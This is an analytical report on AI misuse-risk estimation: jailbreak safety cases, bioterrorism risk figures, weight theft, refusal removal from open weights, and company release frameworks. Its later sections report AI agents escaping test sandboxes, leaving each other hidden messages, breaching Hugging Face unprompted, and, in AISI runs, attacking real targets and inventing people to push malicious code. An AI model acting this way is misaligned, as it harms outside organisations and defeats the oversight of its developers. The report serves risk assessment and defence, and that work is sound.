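
Safeguards that cost 30 weeks remove all of the model's uplift, because an attacker could do the job as quickly without it.

How long a bypass lasts can matter more than how long it takes to find. If a bypass takes four hours to find and keeps working, an attacker loses half a working day, and the share of attackers who finish barely changes, from 13.5% to 13.4%. If the developer closes every bypass within a day, an attacker who needs the model on each of 100 working days has to spend four hours a day finding a new one. That adds up to 10 weeks, and only 5.0% finish. A red team would report four hours in both cases. The second case depends on the developer noticing each bypass, which red-team hours don't measure.

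Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values. For example, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. Both assumptions would understate the risk if more people tried because the route was easier, unless the developer set $a$ high enough to allow for it.

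Under the decision rule, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below $T$. After release, it keeps red-teaming, and testers may look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading above $T$, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that permanently defeats the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed $T$, because attackers still had months of work to do.

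This reasoning assumes that attacks take a long time to cause large-scale harm. If a jailbreak let someone cause such harm within days, a month's delay would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. In 2025, they could argue that models couldn't reliably behave well in safety tests and badly elsewhere. The newest Claude models suspect they are in a test more often than their predecessors did, so a developer would need new evidence for that claim.

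### One estimate, with its numbers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives numbers for the capability side of such a calculation. He estimates the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, both today and if AI helped 10% more people with science degrees to make a virus and also helped them plan an attack. His estimates assume no safeguards. In the table, an arrow marks an input that changes with AI, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

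| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to carry out the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

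Righetti's table labels the third row as the share of attackers who would be stopped, but he calls it a success rate elsewhere, and his results fit a success rate much better.

The totals are about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which allow each input to vary, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Expected deaths in the simulations are 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and he values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

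Multiplying his central figures, including an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, would give about twice as many deaths as his published figures, which appear to be medians of the simulations. Rare, enormous epidemics pull the average above the median, so for a risk like this one, using the median instead of the average can halve the estimate.

The most uncertain input is how many people would try. Suppose we change only the willingness of the science and engineering graduates in the AI scenario.

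| Willing to try, per million | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.06 (Righetti's value) | 1.1% |
| 0.3 (top of his range without AI) | 3.9% |
| 1 (top of the median superforecaster's range) | over 10% |

The difference between the second and third rows is about one graduate in four million, too small for any survey to detect. Righetti's tests show that inputs also reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only these graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

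### Capability sets the size of the loss

A good safeguard score can't make up for a mistake about capability in either calculation. In the safety case, graders compare each answer with what the unsafeguarded model would have given, so the red team measures the fraction of the capability that gets through the safeguards. The absolute size of that capability comes from $p_{\text{pre}}$, which a poor capability test can underestimate.

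Suppose the testers in the invented example elicited too little of the model's capability, and a skilled user could finish the job in 10 weeks instead of 20. The share of attackers who finish is then 2.7 times the estimate, whether the safeguards add no time or 20 weeks.

Righetti's second scenario shows how much harm such an error could do. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, he estimates about 50,000 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000. If safeguards prevent 95% of the extra harm in either case, a developer that believes it has the weaker model expects 600 extra deaths a year. If it actually has the stronger one, it should expect 2,500, and the safeguards would have to prevent 98.8% of the harm to keep deaths at 600. The developer wouldn't know to aim for that, because the result of its safeguard test would still be 95%.

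Capability estimates can also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Most expected AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The same experts estimated how much safeguards would help. Their median baseline forecast for 2028 was a 0.3% risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The forecast rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, but this figure doesn't show how much the AI safeguards would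 achieve alone. The experts also assumed that developers would keep the models' weights private.

### Grading a single jailbreak

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can't wait for a full risk estimate before deciding how urgently to respond. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 suspension, allows a quicker judgment. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The sum of a jailbreak's scores on four axes determines its level.

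| Axis | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts | Adds little to existing tools, or needs an expert to pick out the output that works |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and types of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The AI model does most of the work | The user needs advanced skill with language models |
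| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. If each point stands for a fixed multiple of harm, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the inputs, as some risk calculations do.

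The scale doesn't account for the number of attackers. Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's level when no quick fix exists, but the scale doesn't otherwise account for how long the jailbreak will last. Two jailbreaks at the same level could therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, which is why the Log4Shell jailbreak that would have been serious in 2021 now scores zero. Clymer and colleagues' calculation also depends on other tools, because $U$ subtracts the risk that exists without the assistant. Suppose a competitor in the invented example releases a poorly guarded model that lets attackers finish in 30 weeks. A developer whose own safeguards delay attackers by 10 weeks now adds no risk by this measure. Yet 5.0% of attackers finish, up from 0.7% when neither product existed. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could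 each report no uplift by counting the other's model in the baseline.

This is the right comparison for deciding whether one release makes matters worse. A government concerned with the total harm also needs $R_{\text{post}}$, without the subtraction.

### Are the guesses worth writing down?

Critics can reasonably object that calculations like these make guesses look precise. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are, and the catastrophe being estimated has never happened. In Righetti's review by six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), the low and high estimates differed by a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. Some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. Answers clustered at two extremes on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, so their average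 would describe a view that few people hold.

The reviewers' medians were nevertheless close to Righetti's, at 8,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario compared with his 14,000. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they had read his draft before giving their own numbers.

Breaking the estimate into steps may not help either. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models nine cyberattack scenarios, multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm per attack. A commenter on the paper argued that experts would do better if they were given a description of the AI model and asked for the overall risk. Righetti asked his reviewers for both kinds of estimate. Several adjusted the result implied by their own inputs, but the two kinds of estimate broadly agreed.

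The best reply to the critics is that a developer can't avoid these guesses. Releasing a model because its safeguards seem good enough also assumes something about how many attackers there are and how long they persist. Nobody can dispute those assumptions if the developer hasn't stated them. A developer can also revise written estimates as evidence comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills.

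Comparing two safeguards for the same model also takes fewer guesses, because $a$ and $D$ cancel out in Clymer and colleagues' formula. In the invented example, a 10-week delay cuts successful attacks by 63%, however many attackers there are and however much damage each one does. The cut does depend on their patience, and would be 39% if they persisted twice as long on average. But comparing the risk with $T$ requires both $a$ and $D$, so the decision to release depends on the weakest numbers in the calculation.

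A developer can show that dependence by working backwards from a risk threshold. In Righetti's AI scenario, the annual risk of an epidemic passes 2% once more than about 0.14 science and engineering graduates per million are willing to try. Terrorism experts can't measure that rate, but they can argue about whether it is plausible, which is harder to do with a statement that the residual risk is acceptable.

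## Stolen weights, open release and internal use

The risk calculations so far assume an attacker who uses the product a developer sells and has to get past its safeguards. But thieves can copy the model's weights, anyone can download weights that the developer publishes, and the developer's own staff and test programs often run versions with fewer safeguards. A post-safeguard result is poor evidence about the risk in these cases, because the tested safeguards are either missing or easy to remove.

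*The Safety Gap Toolkit* classifies safeguards by how much control a developer needs over the computers that run the model. That requirement largely determines which safeguards remain in place when the weights are stolen or openly released, or when the model is used internally.

| | Stolen weights | Published weights | Tests and staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the route open? | Only after a successful theft | Always | Always |
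| Dangerous material left out of training | Works until someone trains the model on it | Works until someone trains the model on it | Works |
| Refusal training | Removable | Removable | Often reduced or unfinished |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Gone | Gone | Work only if the developer switches them on |
| Vetting and account bans | Gone | Gone | Staff permissions take their place |
| Withdrawing the model | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

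Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user in June 2026 because it controlled the computers they ran on, but no government order could shut off a stolen or published copy in the same way.

### What a thief gets

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it on his own computers, where the developer can't screen his requests with a classifier, log them or cut off his access. The copy still has its refusal training, but he could remove that with further training, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. If he steals the helpful-only version that the developer made for its capability tests, he doesn't need to do that.

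The thief also has more time than any tester. After a theft, better tools and training methods make the stolen copy more useful, and the developer can't tighten the safeguards on that copy. The pre-release score is therefore an even weaker guide to what the thief will eventually be able to do with the model than to what a customer will be able to do.

Frontier models need expensive hardware and skilled engineers to run, which limits who can use a stolen one. The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case have less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, so they could do almost nothing with the weights on their own. They would need the thief, or a buyer of the weights, to run the model for them.

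### How likely is theft?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, provides the standard framework for this question. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates how feasible each one is for different classes of attacker, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The classes range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed against them. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, SL1 systems can at best defend against amateurs, SL3 concerns more advanced criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

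A security level describes which attackers a developer can expect to keep out. To turn it into a probability, we also need to know how many attackers of each class will try. If class $k$ makes $n_k$ independent attempts a year, each with probability $q_k$ of success, then

$$
p_{\text{theft}} = 1 - \prod_k (1-q_k)^{n_k}
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 20 attempts a year to steal a model's weights and states make two. At one level of security, a criminal attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and a state attempt 5%. Better security lowers these rates to 0.05% and 4%.

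| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals succeed within a year | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| States succeed within a year | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Someone succeeds within a year | 18.4% | 8.8% |

The security improvement cuts the total chance of theft by about half, but it changes the mix of thieves much more. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from states, which would probably use the model differently. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so the model may add little to its biology work. The model may add a lot to the state's hacking, where the state could run thousands of copies at once. The security level therefore affects the harm from theft by changing both how often theft happens and who succeeds.

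The real values of $n_k$ and $q_k$ are very hard to estimate from outside, and a record with no known thefts is weaker evidence of security than it looks. SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that someone could steal and misuse weights without anyone knowing, because an advanced attacker can copy a file without altering it. Suppose five developers have each gone three years without discovering a theft. With 15 developer-years of data, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 20% per developer per year, or 40% if developers notice only half of all thefts.

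Developers can make weights harder to steal by storing them in fewer places. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move them increasingly into data centres. But securing the weights doesn't protect the techniques used to build the model. In a follow-up study, RAND points out that these are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival with those techniques and enough computing power could train a model that never had any safeguards.

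### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the model's refusals, so the important result is how much the model can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) introduced software to measure this in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* and tested it on Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They call the difference between the original model and the version without refusals the safety gap.

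The group removed refusals with two published methods, one that trains the model further and one that changes the weights without training. They then measured knowledge, compliance and answer quality. The knowledge test was WMDP-Bio, the biology counterpart of the mildly worded multiple-choice chemistry questions that Bowen and colleagues had used. The group recorded which option the model gave the highest probability instead of waiting for an answer, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew. To measure compliance, they had another AI model write 283 dangerous questions about biological weapons and counted how often each Llama model answered. To measure quality, they had an AI judge grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

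| Measure | Original models | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | about 55% | little change |
| Accuracy, 405 billion parameters | about 85% | little change |
| Compliance with dangerous requests | typically under 5% | up to 95% |
| Accuracy multiplied by compliance | under 0.05 for most sizes | rises with size |
| Quality of harmless answers | baseline | 10 to 30 points lower after further training, similar with the other method |

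Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to get a rough measure of how much danger a model poses to the public. For most of the original, safeguarded models, the product stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often than the rest. Testing only these models would therefore have made the smallest and the largest look about equally safe, even though the largest knew far more.

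The accuracy figures understate that difference, because guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, a model with 55% accuracy knows about 40% of the answers, and one with 85% knows about 80%. The largest model therefore knew roughly twice as many answers as the smallest. It also lost the least quality when the group removed the models' refusals through further training.

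Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model which answers harmless questions correctly would also answer dangerous ones correctly, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger. They tested only two families of models, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which are old and had only basic refusal training. Both showed the same pattern. The group still strongly criticized developers' practice in 2025. Meta generally published no figures for dangerous capabilities, Alibaba published a short refusal test, and DeepSeek published no safety tests at all. As far as the group knew, none of these developers had tested a version with its refusals removed. OpenAI ran a tougher form of that test on gpt-oss before publishing its weights.

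To make safeguards harder to remove, some researchers have trained models so that later fine-tuning does not bring back dangerous behaviour, but others found that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could defeat this protection. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on this method in open models that work with proteins. It found that filtering reduced the targeted ability without doing much damage to the rest, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect.

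Filtering still changes what an attacker has to do. Refusal training hides knowledge that is already in the weights, and the Llama results show how easily an attacker can uncover it. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes expertise he may be hoping to get from the model. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model after training it on the missing material, because testing only the filtered model would measure what someone gets without trying to undo the filter.

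### How long a closed model stays ahead

Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve, because an attacker who can't get past those safeguards can wait for an open model that can do the same work. In mid-2026 AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In July AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another open model, also trailed the leading US closed models in cyber capability.

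The lag gives an upper limit on how long perfect safeguards could keep an ability out of public hands. In the invented example of a job that takes 20 weeks with an unsafeguarded model and 50 weeks without one, suppose that nobody ever gets past the safeguards of a closed model. An attacker starts work unaided on the day of its release, and after $L$ weeks an open model of equal ability appears and he uses it for the rest of the job. He finishes after

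$$
L + 20\left(1 - \frac{L}{50}\right) \text{ weeks}
$$

| Attacker's situation | Weeks needed | Share of attackers who finish |
|---|---|---|
| No open equivalent ever appears | 50 | 0.7% |
| Open equivalent after 7 months | 38 | 2.2% |
| Open equivalent after 4 months | 30 | 4.9% |
| Starts once the open equivalent exists | 20 | 13.5% |

Cutting the lag from seven months to four more than doubles the share who finish, even though the closed model's safeguards are perfect in both cases. Anyone who starts later does as well as if the closed model had never had safeguards. The post-safeguard result would be the same in every row, so it can't be used to detect any of these differences.

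The AISI figures come from cyber tests, and the gap in biology may differ. They also rest on only two open models, and an open developer could stop publishing its strongest models. But if the lag held, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027.

### Tests with the safeguards off

A company's staff and test programs use a model for months before anyone outside the company can, often without the safeguards that the customers' version will have. Capability tests have to be run without those safeguards, and two incidents in July 2026 showed that the tests themselves can cause harm.

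OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and left out the classifiers that block high-risk cyber work in its products. In a longer technical report published in August, OpenAI added that the models also lacked the standing instructions that tell its coding product to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The main remaining protection was a sandbox meant to keep the models off the internet.

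On 8 July, AI agents running in these tests reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. Although no person had told them to attack anyone, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

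An internal research model did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so post-safeguard tests of a product would not have covered it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In May, agents in other runs had used the same internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about in early July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.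 OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warning signs.

The choices that make a capability test more accurate also made this one more dangerous. To find the models' maximum ability, OpenAI gave some of them far more room to reason than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Better elicitation requires hard tasks, large budgets and no interference, and an agent that keeps trying under those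 conditions is more likely to try something outside the test.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that its product safeguards would have stopped the attack. In its evaluations, the cyber classifiers flagged the models' work on high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the coding product's standing instructions and software cut the rate of attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline, and the auto-review system flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

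OpenAI later extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tested the new monitor on a simulation of the incident. The monitor would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

This evidence has the same weakness as Anthropic's "over 99%" figure for its retrained Fable classifier. OpenAI designed the new monitor after studying the incident and then tested it on the same incident, so success was almost guaranteed. A new incident in September was a better test. A model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be sealed off, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The monitoring worked on an unstaged escape, but the sandbox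 had failed again. OpenAI has since used its own strongest models to attack the rebuilt containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes the results, which include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. During training, though, it still relies almost entirely on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the models will behave well.

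The July incident is also relevant to weight theft, because if agents could take administrator control of a service inside OpenAI's research systems, a skilled human intruder might have done so too. The technical report doesn't establish that anyone could have reached the weights from there, and the weights may have had much stronger protection. In their 16 October guidance, which focuses on unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, US government agencies ask operators to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

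### An incident at the UK institute

The UK institute's own testing went wrong in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have both advantages. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

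| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate for Mythos 5 isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves like this. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds.

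The two models in the table with any unsanctioned actions were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, were the models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attacks, also in July 2026. FAR.AI tested whether people could get dangerous help from a product with safeguards, whereas in the AISI tests the safeguards were off and nobody was trying to cause harm.

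AISI's security team noticed the activity through general network monitoring, not a monitor watching the test, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and review how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing.

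AISI also studied the behaviour more safely by running OpenAI's models in a simulated internet with their cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state plainly what was in scope. The model may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limit of its results.

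For internal use, then, the risk depends on something that neither a capability test nor a post-safeguard result measures: how often the model attempts something harmful that nobody asked for. If a developer makes $N$ runs a year, the model attempts an attack in a share $a$ of them, and containment stops a share $k$ of the attempts, the expected number of incidents is

$$
N\,a\,(1-k)
$$

If containment stops 99% of attempts, a model that tries in 29.2% of runs causes an incident about once every 340 runs, and one that tries in 6.3% causes one about every 1,600. Real rates should be much lower, since AISI designed its simulation to bring the behaviour out. But $N$ can be very large. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases, about one in 47,000 runs, in which a model had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective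 right*. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

### Does unmitigated capability measure the risk?

These three routes support the strong claim that unmitigated capability is the real measure of a model's risk, and that a post-safeguard result describes a temporary condition of one product. Refusal training is easy to remove, and classifiers and monitors are lost when the developer loses control of the model. Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model's capabilities. Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that testing an open-weight model with its safeguards on gives a misleading estimate of the harm malicious users could do with it.

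Capability also rises faster than developers adopt safeguards. AISI had expected Zero Energy, its simulated company network, to remain unbeaten through 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

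The same test also gives reasons to doubt the claim. The simulated network had no security team watching it, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. With better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide, the models might have done better, so the result could overstate or understate what they could do in a real attack. The test shows that the models can do something difficult, but estimating harm also requires knowing who would use that ability, against what defences, and what they could have done without it.

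The last of these matters most for closed models. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that exists without the developer's model, and the sum over routes can do the same. If $h(c_{\text{pub}})$ is the harm that public models already make possible, the harm a company adds is

$$
\Delta = \sum_r p_r \,\max\!\big(0,\; h(c_r) - h(c_{\text{pub}})\big)
$$

The invented model from earlier has a 1% chance of being successfully jailbroken and a 2% chance of being stolen, and its full capability would cause 100 units of harm.

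| Harm that public models already make possible | Harm this company adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The company's capability is the same in every row, but the harm it adds falls from 3 units to none, which is a good reason not to use unmitigated capability to measure one company's contribution. The total column supports the case for measuring unmitigated capability, because once an open model catches up, everyone has the full capability and the total reaches the 100 units that the capability score indicated.

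For a decision to publish weights, the claim is nearly right. Anyone can use the model, people will remove its refusals, and the developer can't undo the release. The developer should therefore judge the model by its capability after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, discounting only what other open models can already do. For a product that the developer controls, the claim is wrong in the short run. Safeguards determine how many people can reach the capability, the developer can improve them in days, and a theft that needs a state's resources is much less likely than a jailbreak. Capability still determines how much security the weights need, even if the product has never been jailbroken.

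Capability alone is a poor guide to the risks of internal use. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was more worrying in AISI's simulation because it attacked out-of-scope targets nearly five times as often. OpenAI's standing instructions cut that kind of behaviour to a small fraction of its baseline without making the model less capable. A developer that knows only how capable its model is can't tell whether a sandbox is enough for the next test.

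A closed model's safeguards protect the public only until an equally capable open model appears, which takes four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to AISI's figures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design of Zero Energy, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. It still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which they have time to do in those months.

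## What company policies and laws ask for

Developers and lawmakers have written rules for making decisions based on test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made release depend on a model's score after mitigation, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that score with a judgment about the safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets California and European Union requirements.

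| Rule | What triggers a duty | What permits release | Who decides | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk level without mitigations | A post-mitigation level of "medium" or lower | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Staff and board see reports and decisions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability, tested with almost no refusals | A judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Public gets test results, reasoning and, above High, safeguards, with redactions |
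| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 | A written argument about the remaining risk | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Public gets Risk Reports, with redactions |
| California and EU rules, as OpenAI applies them | Capability tier | Residual risk within "acceptable levels" | OpenAI | Regulators and public get model reports and system cards |

### The score after mitigation

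In 2023 OpenAI rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It planned to run the same evaluations on two versions of each model, one without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation). OpenAI would fine-tune the pre-mitigation version for the particular misuse being tested, and a "high" result on that version obliged the company to tighten security against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation level was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that level was "high" or lower.

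The rule matched each measurement to a sensible purpose, since a thief gets the unguarded model and a customer gets the guarded one. Its weakness was the way OpenAI would obtain the post-mitigation score. Suppose the unguarded model passes 80% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test, and 60% counts as "high". If the guarded version refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and does the rest equally well, its score is

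$$
0.8\,(1-r)
$$

A model that scores 80% when it refuses nothing would drop below 60% if it refused slightly more than a quarter of the tasks. It would then count as "medium" and qualify for release, though someone with a working jailbreak could still get it to score nearly 80%.

OpenAI intended to test the version with safeguards in its "worst known case", which should have included jailbreaks. The score would then have depended on which jailbreaks the testers knew. It also couldn't reflect every mitigation the company had in mind. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be enough to lower the risk to "medium", but restricting who can use a model doesn't change its test score.

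### Separate reports on capability and safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, calling this a "flawed approach". It now tests capability on a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

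If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action. So if the tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the company may never have to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI treats any one-time capability result as a lower bound and promises to take the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't state how large a margin it leaves.

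For a model at or above High, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and the residual risk. OpenAI's examples of evidence include how much a red team achieves with given resources, how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can open without detection. These are close to the inputs Clymer and colleagues use in their safety case. A capability test can't provide most of this evidence.

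OpenAI also promises to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework gives no values for these thresholds or for acceptable residual risk. Two people at OpenAI could therefore read the same Safeguards Report, reach opposite conclusions, and both be following the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon after the change, calls the new structure more sensible but argues that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". By contrast, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer had to keep expected harm below a set number.

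OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a competitor's new model can't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous. But the advisory group does consider other companies' models when it judges the safeguards. OpenAI may also require less of its own safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. This is reasonable if the competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, but weak safeguards may still be more protective than a careless competitor's.

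OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. In 2023 the company said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and mitigations. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

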